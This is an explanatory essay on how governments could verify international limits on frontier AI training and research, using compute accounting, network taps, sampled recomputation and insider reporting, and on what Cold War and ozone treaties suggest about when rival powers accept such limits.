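A government checking whether its rival was cheating would start with compute, which is much harder to hide than ideas or data. Frontier training needs tens of thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher notes that chips and data centres are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint.

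*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a state's chips did the work it declared and that this work followed the rules. They must also confirm that the state declared all its work, both at data centres they know about and at ones they don't. The paper's methods are for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so smaller users could carry on without inspectors.

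### Checking a declared data centre

Each government would first declare its large data centres and the chips in them. Operators would report their main users and how much computing each did, and developers would report their large models.

Inspectors would then compare the declared chips with factory and sales records. Suppose the records show that a country received 2 million chips, but it declares only 1.9 million and can prove it scrapped 60,000. The missing 40,000 are only 2% of the total, but they could be enough to train a frontier model. China makes some of its own AI chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

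Visits to the data centres would confirm that the chips were where the government said they were. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya of MIRI proposes monitoring who enters a site and which devices they touch, along with random inspections of the equipment. These measures would not show what the chips were computing, so inspectors would also install network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap on every cable that carries data between a cluster and the outside world.

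The taps must not reveal the operator's model or its customers' conversations to a rival. Each tap therefore turns the data into a hash, a short string of characters. Nobody can recover the data from the hash, but any change to the data would produce a different hash. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.

Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. The operator loads the data into a sealed computing facility with no outside connection. Computers there check that the data match the hashes, then run the declared model on the recorded inputs and compare its outputs with the recorded ones. If the chips had been training another model, the outputs would not match. The inspectors learn only what the two governments have agreed to disclose, such as whether each record passed.

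Recomputation may give slightly different outputs even when the operator is honest, because chips round off numbers as they calculate and the result can depend on the order of addition. Engineers have to make the software repeat its calculations exactly or work out how much difference to allow.

Even if the match succeeds, the chips may also have done undeclared work. To check, inspectors would need to compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done, perhaps using power meters. If the chips ran at full power for 24 hours but the declared work accounts for only 18, the operator would have to explain the other six.

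The hardest part to agree on may be who makes the equipment. Cankaya recalls in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that researchers spent three decades trying and failing to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust. The *System Overview* tries to avoid this problem by letting each side supply its own processors for the same job and compare the results. The operator would also receive a copy of everything the taps sent out, so it could look for leaks. Guards and inspectors would prevent tampering with the devices.

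Even if all this worked, it would show only that a state had described its computing accurately. To find out whether a model was permitted, inspectors would have to test it, possibly in the same sealed facility. Baker and colleagues add that governments would still need to know whether the rule itself made anyone safer.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a declared data centre has 100,000 H100s. The operator says the chips only serve customers, but 1% of them are secretly training a new model. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, those 1,000 chips will take 29 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the MIRI draft.

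Inspectors divide the data centre's work into records, each covering one minute on an eight-chip server. That makes 18 million records a day, and the inspectors recompute ten of them, chosen at random. Each record they choose has a 1% chance of coming from the secret training run. Over 29 days they check 290 records, and the chance that none comes from the run is 0.99²⁹⁰, or just over 5%. If they check 16 records a day instead, that chance falls below 1% over the same period. Recomputing each day's 16 records would take a similar server about 16 minutes.

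Running more slowly would not help a cheat avoid detection, because the odds depend on the total amount of forbidden computing. If the operator used 100 chips instead of 1,000, each record checked would be one-tenth as likely to expose the run, but the run would last ten times as long. Inspectors would check 2,900 records in that time and would again have just over a 5% chance of missing it.

These figures assume that recomputation exposes every forbidden record in the sample. If it exposed only half, inspectors would need to check twice as many records. *Fides*, an open-source program that simulates such checks, gives similar results. In its example, inspectors have about a 46% chance of catching a small amount of covert training in any one period, and more than a 99.7% chance after ten periods. The program uses simulated records, so it tests the mathematics of sampling but not whether the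 taps work.

Random checks are much less likely to catch rare violations. If a treaty banned the use of approved models for certain cyberattacks, the evidence might be in a single record out of 18 million. Cankaya considers this the hardest kind of violation to detect. A limit on training is easier to enforce because a large training run leaves many records.

Inspectors would also get false alarms. At 16 records a day, they would make about 5,800 checks a year at this one site. If faults caused one honest record in 1,000 to fail, they would find about six mismatches a year even if no one cheated. They could then check another 1,000 records. An honest operator would have about one more mismatch, while one that used 1% of its chips for secret training would have about 11. Cankaya wants the two governments to agree on such a procedure in advance, because an agreement could collapse if they treated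 every fault as cheating, and it could not deter anyone if they always accepted faults as the explanation.

The checks do not have to be perfect, because a state that wants to cheat in secret has to avoid detection every time. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time was enough to deter a rational government. Sampling could give a much higher chance of detection at declared sites, if the equipment worked.

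### How much of this exists

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check an agreement and think a complete version of any one could confirm compliance.

| Approach | How it would help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep a protected record of their work | A state may not trust the supplier, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Inspectors compare data traffic with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
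| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors check that declared work adds up | Requires separate trusted computers and solutions to open technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |

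Governments could use the last three with relatively little preparation. If each independently had a 40% chance of exposing a violation, together they would have a 78% chance. The real figure would probably be lower, because workers too loyal or frightened to report a violation would also be more likely to lie about it in interviews.

The three technical approaches are much less ready. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, drawing on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. But they expect that a determined state could get around these approaches until engineers make substantial progress. Many of the devices do not exist yet or have never faced a serious attempt to defeat them.

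Amodo Design, a hardware firm, is making prototypes of the taps and recomputation equipment for Plan A. Its status report covers 17 engineering tasks and, according to *Fides*, rates only four as active and most of the rest as not started or not on track. Work on recomputation methods is under way, but nobody has started on the new kinds of tap or on software that repeats a model's calculations exactly. The security of the recomputation servers is not on track.

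These ratings make it doubtful that a full system could be ready soon. Cankaya wants one that countries could deploy in weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. It would work with existing chips, because new AI hardware takes years to arrive. But the *System Overview* is a working draft, and those figures are requirements for a system that engineers still have to design and test. Cankaya also writes that securing the supply chain for the processor inside a tap takes years, even when only one government has to trust it.

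A short, complete shutdown would be among the easier rules to check, because a data centre that draws almost no power is not training a frontier model, and inspectors could confirm this with fairly simple instruments. Proving which version of a model is running also looks possible with current methods, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), and companies have a commercial reason to develop this because it would help them detect tampering. In a discussion of Cankaya's proposal, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one participant suggests starting with checks on models in use and auditing new models afterwards until checks on training are ready.

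Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed facility. Such a proof shows mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so a developer could prove that a training run had obeyed a limit without showing anyone the model. *Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training* lists 13 open problems to solve before such a system could be used.

Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concludes that there are workable ways to verify some AI agreements, and that research now would lower the cost and security risks of verifying later ones. Harack is more pessimistic about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where political obstacles are severe. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions may therefore be harder to verify than a limit on large training runs, even though it requires much less of the two governments.

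### Hidden data centres

Taps cannot record anything at a site that inspectors do not know about. Cankaya and colleagues leave undeclared compute out of their proposal entirely.

Plan A expects governments to be able to account for about 99% of AI compute. The other 1% of the world's stock would be equivalent to 171,000 H100s. The next table shows how many H100s it takes to complete a training run in 100 days, with each chip again running at about 40% of its rated speed.

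| Operations in the training run | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 289,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 |
| 10²⁴ | 290 |

One percent of the world's compute would be nearly six times what a run of 10²⁶ operations needs, but much of the missing 1% would probably belong to many small owners around the world. A secret project would have to collect enough chips in one country, connect them and supply them with power, and each step could attract attention. A government that had diverted chips before signing the agreement would have an easier task.

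The AI Futures Project seems to have modelled this case. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes an estimate of around a 10% chance that such a project would reach the level of top human experts by 2040 without being detected. That is far below the roughly even chance that the agreement itself would fail, which suggests that politics is the bigger threat. But a 10% chance would matter a great deal to a government that expected to lose its independence if such a project succeeded.

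To find hidden sites, inspectors could use satellite images, financial audits and information from the companies that supply data centres. They would also rely on insiders to expose secret projects. Suppose 200 people work on one, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of exposing it in any year. The chance that at least one does so within ten years is about 86%. If fear or loyalty reduced each person's chance to 1 in 10,000, the total would fall to 18%. It would also fall to 18% if each person's chance stayed the same but AI did most of the work, so that the project needed only 20 people. Secret projects may therefore become easier to hide as AI takes over more of the research.

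Smaller forbidden training runs would be harder to detect. A run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 290 chips for 100 days, fewer than the thousands that Baker and colleagues had in mind. The MIRI draft's rule on clusters larger than 16 H100s would cover such a run, but inspectors would have to find many more sites.

### What better algorithms do to compute limits

The number of chips a secret project needs also depends on how efficiently it uses them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan wrote that recent gains in capability had come mainly from better algorithms. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind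 Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If outsiders were wrong about how much compute a well-known American company used, a government without inspectors could easily misjudge a secretive rival's.

The disclosure makes some proposed limits look far too high. MacAskill's international project would require approval only for training runs outside it that exceed 10²⁷ operations, so members could have trained most of the 2026 Claude models without approval. The MIRI limit of 10²⁴ is much stricter, but algorithmic progress would let developers train more capable models within it. A model that now takes 10²⁶ operations would fit under the limit in about four years if efficiency improved threefold a year, or in little more than one year if it improved 60-fold, both rates that Barnett cites.

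LessWrong forum user backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. If frontier models need less compute than expected, Plan A's policy of publishing new algorithms could become dangerous sooner. Another participant concluded that a pause could not last as long as Plan A assumed.

A third participant, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" Claude models might not include the strongest ones. Nesov guesses that one of these took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. Matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations, or 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. That many chips would be difficult to hide, but the figure rests on one person's guesses and would fall as methods improve further.

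Governments could respond by lowering the limit. Anthropic has recommended since June that regulation of large developers start at 10²⁵ operations, and McCandlish conceded that this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the lower figure could burden smaller developers and help the richest laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The lower limit would also not work for long, because a tenfold reduction offsets about two years of progress at the threefold rate and less than seven months at the 60-fold rate.

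A better answer may be to limit the compute that companies use for research, since they need chips to discover better algorithms as well as to use them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work by AI and compute means the chips that run experiments. If a company cut its research compute to 30% of the previous level and kept the same labour, progress would fall to 0.3^0.45, or about 58%, of its former speed.

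*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a limit of this kind. In its example, a company that uses 66% of its compute to make AI more capable cuts that share to 20%, and uses 51% to serve customers. Companies would log every job, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic audit would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, but think stronger checks could limit the error to about 6%.

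Auditors would also have to decide which research makes AI more capable, and settling disputes about what chips were used for would be harder than counting them. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work towards the limit than let harmful work escape it. That is sensible if the aim is to slow progress, but it would also restrict some safety research.

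An agreement could also limit results instead of compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Unlike compute, loss would at least reflect better algorithms. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that a measure of OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

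Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, creating new safety risks. Anthropic would instead consider what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing its successors. These measures reflect the danger more directly, but a rival would need much more access to check them than to count chips.

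### Checking what researchers do

Scher lists 28 ways to enforce a research ban like the one in the MIRI draft, including whistleblower rewards, search warrants, auditors who work inside AI companies, and AI systems that review code for forbidden experiments. Some of the 28 are not ready for use.

Cheating would be hard to detect mainly because a new idea may need very little computing. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s would cost about $250,000 at the prices in the MIRI draft. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

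However, an idea that works on eight chips may fail on 10,000. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by only 10% in a small training run but fourfold in a large one. Researchers limited to small clusters might never discover its value. Limits on compute and limits on research therefore support each other, since a government that hides a few researchers still has to find enough chips to test their best ideas.

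Monitoring researchers may be easier than finding chips, because few people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Many work for known companies, where auditors could review experiments and employees from different departments could sign statements that no forbidden work was taking place. For secret projects, Scher suggests paying whistleblowers and offering asylum to their families. An American programme for reporting financial crime offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A researcher in a secret Chinese or American government laboratory would face much greater risks, so the reward might need to be larger.

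Scher guesses that a ban would reduce work on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its previous level, because most people and investors obey the law. This is speculative, but even a reduction to 10% would slow progress greatly. In the model Tadepalli uses, cutting both labour and research compute to 10% cuts the speed of progress to 10%, so a threefold improvement that now takes a year would take ten. If the current rate is 60-fold a year, however, a ban that worked this well would still allow a 60-fold improvement over a decade. A halt lasting decades would therefore have to lower its compute limit from time to time.

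The estimate also assumes that people do the research. Once AI systems can do most of it, a state could copy them instead of recruiting more scientists, and smaller models might run on consumer hardware. Scher's list therefore includes preventing the development and spread of AI systems that can do AI research. If it is too late for that, inspectors will have to monitor the systems. Scher thinks this raises fewer moral and legal objections than closely monitoring researchers.

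## What has led rival powers to accept limits before

Network taps and inspectors are useful only if a government lets its rival bring them in. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about inspections for more than forty years. They accepted some limits while each had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at the other, and rejected other limits that could have saved both a lot of money. Those decisions, together with the bans on biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals, give some idea of what the United States and China would need before accepting limits on AI.

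### Atomic energy in 1946

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for the international control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, starting with uranium mines, and send inspectors into every country. No great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls worked. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that countries outlaw and destroy atomic weapons first and arrange the controls afterwards. A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

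Leaders were warned about nuclear weapons before the first one was used. In April 1945 the US Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told President Harry Truman that the bomb might destroy modern civilisation. Mian and Pelopidas (2022) argue that the people who began the development of nuclear weapons understood from the start that it could end in catastrophe. Even after Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everyone what a single bomb could do, the American and Soviet governments did not agree on limits.

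Because only the United States had the bomb, each side's plan was unattractive to the other. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its bomb project and admitted inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Even after the United States scrapped them, its scientists would have known how to build more. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have lost its advantage before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing.

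A halt to frontier AI would raise a similar complaint, because researchers in the leading country would keep what they had learned. But Chinese models are only months behind American ones, whereas the Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946, so a freeze would leave China much closer to equality than the Soviet Union was then.

### Treating a danger as a threat to all humanity

Political scientists say leaders "securitise" an issue when they persuade people that it threatens survival and justifies measures outside normal politics. Macrosecuritisation means doing this on behalf of all humanity. The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears studied why it usually fails. According to an abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page, his dissertation examined atomic control in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention and AI since 2014.

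Sears found that limits on a dangerous technology depend mainly on whether the great powers agree, since no world government can act for humanity. Leaders have to weigh the claim that the technology endangers everyone against the claim that a rival will get it first. If they fear the rival more, they build it. Sears thought that which fear is stronger depends on how stable the balance of power is, how strong the domestic groups promoting each claim are, and what the leaders themselves believe.

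Matthew Rendall writes in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of his *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), that Truman was only half persuaded of the need for extraordinary measures to control nuclear weapons and that Stalin seems never to have considered them. By the time most people recognised the danger, institutions had formed around the weapons that made them hard to remove. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects. Florian Rabitz describes a similar problem for new technologies in general, where uncertainty and unequal capacities prevent cooperation early on and lock-in limits it later.

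Rendall also thinks governments neglect dangers that are unlikely in any one year. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, it would be about 4% over a four-year presidency and 63% over a century. Each president could reasonably hope to leave office before anything happened. AI companies may face a similar temptation, because each new model brings in money and will probably not be the one that causes a disaster. The comparison is weaker if people have to survive the danger of superintelligence only once. Rendall doubts that once would be enough, since the alignment problem might not stay solved.

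How often macrosecuritisation has failed depends on what counts as success. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, conclude that no attempt has succeeded for nuclear weapons or climate change. Consistent with this, no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. Sears counted biological weapons among the issues on which the great powers had agreed. In the tribute *Nathan Sears*, Haydn Belfield (2023) questions this example because the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale, and suggests the limits on missile defence as a better one.

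Governments can also accept limits out of self-interest. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences because each thought a treaty would make it safer or save it money. Washington and Beijing might limit AI without adopting a humanitarian standard if each believed that losing control of AI would destroy its own country too.

### The missile crisis and the test ban

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers. Finke cites a report that President John F. Kennedy put the chance that it would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke thinks such strong beliefs explain why states later accepted international nuclear inspections they might otherwise have rejected as intrusive. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

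Test ban negotiations had begun in 1958, and radioactive fallout had made atmospheric tests unpopular before the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis did not settle the dispute over underground tests, which instruments could not always distinguish from earthquakes. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. Each government based its number on a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept, rather than on seismology. Inspectors would also have had opportunities to spy.

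The negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests. Kennedy won over American military leaders partly by promising a vigorous programme of underground testing, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Both superpowers carried out most of their nuclear tests after 1963. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development.

A serious AI accident could lead to a similar bargain, in which governments quickly agree to limit whatever is easy to check and companies shift their effort elsewhere. Governments might cap the largest training runs, for example, and companies might put more computing into research on algorithms instead. An accident might also frighten only one of the two governments. The missile crisis threatened both countries at once, but Chinese officials could blame an American AI accident on American carelessness.

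Daley describes a modest agreement that might still be worth having. The United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size and let each other monitor them, without having to stop them. This would reduce the chance of a surprise. But a country that expected its lead to become a permanent monopoly would have little reason to warn its rival.

### Why inspections can be dangerous

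The dispute over three or seven inspections illustrates a more general problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that monitoring under an agreement must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side could gain by using the information to attack or to build better weapons. They call the conflict between these requirements the transparency–security trade-off.

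In their model, a state decides whether to arm in secret. Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring the delay before payoffs arrive, that it has a 20% chance of completing a new weapon in each period. The weapon would be worth 30, and trying to build it costs 1. Cheating then has an expected value of 0.2 × 30 − 1, or 5. The state loses the benefits of the agreement, worth 10, if it completes the weapon or if its rival catches it trying. If the chance of detection is t, the expected loss is:

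(0.2 + 0.8t) × 10

This equals 5 when t is 37.5%, so monitoring must catch at least 37.5% of attempts. Now suppose that inspections that catch more than 60% of attempts also reveal so much about the inspected state's defences that its rival would want to attack. An agreement can then work if the detection rate is between 37.5% and 60%. If the weapon were worth 40 instead of 30, deterrence would require a detection rate of at least 62.5%, so no level of inspection could deter cheating without giving the rival a reason to attack.

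AI could make this range very narrow, because a decisive strategic advantage would be extremely valuable. In the same model, however, an agreement would always be possible if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, no matter how tempting it was to cheat. Hashes and sealed computing facilities would help by letting inspectors check compliance more thoroughly without learning more about anything else. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that every agreement with monitoring involves some trade-off, although its severity varies.

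Coe and Vaynman use the trade-off to explain why Iraq resisted inspections after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. Under an AI treaty, the owner of a data centre that also served an intelligence agency might likewise refuse to admit inspectors, even if it had no forbidden model.

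States can avoid the trade-off if they can see enough without inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. They did not limit aircraft or armies, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and conscription could quickly expand an army. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would reveal how weak its forces were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called "the bareness of the cupboard". A country short of AI chips might oppose inspections for the same reason.

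### What satellites could count

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, but the talks failed. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers in the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which let each side count the other's launchers without inspections. Each government also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

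The balance of power had also changed. In 1964 the United States had several times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have locked in Soviet inferiority. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more than the United States. Rough parity might therefore explain the agreement just as well as satellites do, and there is no historical case in which only one of the two changed.

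SALT I did not limit the number of warheads inside each missile, which satellites could not see. The United States and the Soviet Union put several warheads on their missiles, and the number of their strategic warheads more than doubled during the 1970s. A treaty that limits chips could fail in a similar way, because companies would still be free to find better algorithms.

The United States and the Soviet Union also signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972, which restricted each to 200 interceptors at two sites. This is the closest precedent for limiting a technology that might defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. But missile defences were expensive and unreliable at the time, so neither country gave up much. AI, by contrast, is already profitable, and its developers expect far more from it.

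*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) explains how the Nixon administration combined three aims in the ABM Treaty: reducing weapons, making war less likely, and gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union. People who disagreed about arms control could therefore support it for different reasons. The Senate approved it 88 to 2. An American coalition for limiting AI might also include both people who fear superintelligence and people who mainly want to hold China back. However, the second group's reasons would make the limit less attractive to Beijing.

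Parity between rivals would make an equal limit on AI seem fairer, but as Gan shows, it would also shorten the time a rival needs to turn a breakout into a lead. Daley adds that the nuclear treaties rested partly on both sides accepting that each could destroy the other, which may have no equivalent in an AI race. An analysis in War on the Rocks looks beyond the American and Russian experience. It questions whether agreements must preserve parity and finds that states can limit arms even when relations are tense.

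Monitoring helps only if a government acts on what it finds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process, though it has not always done so. In 1983 American satellites detected a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of a violation, and in 1989 Moscow admitted it and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States could safely wait six years because one radar could not defeat its nuclear forces, but in Gan's example a state has at most a year to respond to an AI breakout. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) therefore stresses quick detection, along with rules that governments can update as the technology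 changes.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but created no inspection system. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, because they added little to its security when it had nuclear weapons and because it did not want poorer countries to acquire a cheap alternative.

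The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The treaty had been easy to sign because it required few sacrifices, but the Soviet Union could also break it with little risk of being caught.

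According to Daley, Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* argues that the prospects for arms control depend partly on whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is embedded in ordinary industry. A missile silo has no civilian purpose and stays in one place, but a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspecting it may reveal a company's trade secrets. Politics also contributed to the failure of later negotiations to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, amid disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

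Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be more like a missile than a fermenter, because other states could tell it apart from civilian AI and it would be separate from the wider economy. That might be true of a dedicated government project, but it is less true of today's companies. Daley places large AI data centres somewhere between a missile silo and a fermenter. They are big enough to find, but a single one may support commercial products, intelligence analysis and military research.

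Uppsala University (2026) finds that oversight in arms control often increases with the danger of the weapon. Biological weapons are an obvious exception. For AI, it describes reporting requirements and rules triggered by a model's capabilities as more feasible than deep access to AI systems and training data. Such measures would be a useful start, but the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a determined government can secretly break an agreement if nobody checks its reports.

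### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, fearing that inspectors would learn about its other weapons. American officials eventually concluded that the proposal was too dangerous for the United States as well, because Soviet inspectors could have entered factories with secret stealth and radar technology.

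The second round produced a narrower system. The American proposal would station inspectors at one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether each missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Both governments knew that some violations might escape detection but considered the checks good enough, and they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991.

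The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 extended on-site inspection to long-range nuclear weapons. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. Governments don't always remain willing to accept such openness. In the negotiations for New START, signed in 2010, Russia sought weaker verification than the treaty eventually included, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

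Sealed AI facilities, like the missile sensor and the warhead covers, are meant to let inspectors check one fact without seeing anything else. Daley calls this property "filterability" and doubts that anyone can yet guarantee it against a hostile state. Even simple reports on chip use, collected over several years and compared with power records or job advertisements, might reveal how a laboratory works. Better AI would help inspectors infer secrets as well as detect cheating. Governments might then share less data, which would leave more doubt about compliance and lead their rivals to demand more access.

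New procedures only partly explain the INF Treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, and Coe and Vaynman report that the political leadership came to suspect the armed forces of opposing inspections to hide waste and incompetence. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make arms control possible.

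Ronald Reagan's reputation as an anti-communist made it hard for opponents to portray the INF Treaty as weakness, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. Jimmy Carter had signed SALT II in 1979 but asked the Senate to set it aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Other presidents have made concessions to win support, as Kennedy did in 1963. Barack Obama promised about $85 billion for nuclear weapons facilities and programmes while seeking votes for New START. To win support for an AI treaty, a president might have to offer more money for defence or for the companies that would lose business, and some of that money could speed up the competition the treaty was supposed to slow.

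### The ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which first cut CFC production and later phased out most of these chemicals. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

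CFC producers could adapt by selling substitutes. DuPont, the largest, expected to do so and supported international limits in 1986. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. It also gave developing countries extra time to comply, and in 1990 richer countries agreed to pay for their conversion. China and India joined after that agreement.

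An American government study estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost even if no other country acted, so the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma. A country that kept making CFCs gained some business but no power over its rivals. Scientists could also detect large violations by sampling the air, which exposed no military or commercial secrets. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned chemical. They later traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

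Like ozone-depleting chemicals, AI threatens people everywhere and has few major producers. But air samples can't reveal a secret training run, and no existing safer product would replace everything frontier AI might do. Specialised models for medicine or science could do some of it. Access to existing models, or a share of the profits from later ones, could serve the same purpose as the ozone fund.

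### The conditions compared

The cases suggest seven conditions that might help rivals agree. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Case | Shared belief in the danger | Shock | Rough parity | Can be checked at tolerable exposure | Low cost to industry | Side payments | Leaders carry opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic control, 1946 | Weak | Yes | No | No | Yes | Offered | Untested | No agreement |
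| Test ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, except underground | Yes | To the US military | Yes | Partial ban |
| SALT I and ABM, 1972 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes, by satellite | Yes | To the US military | Yes | Limits on launchers and defences |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Partly | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Few | Yes, in the US | Ban broken in secret |
| INF and START, 1987–91 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, after redesign | Yes | Few | Yes | Large cuts |
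| Ozone, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes, with substitutes | Large | Yes | Near-complete phase-out |

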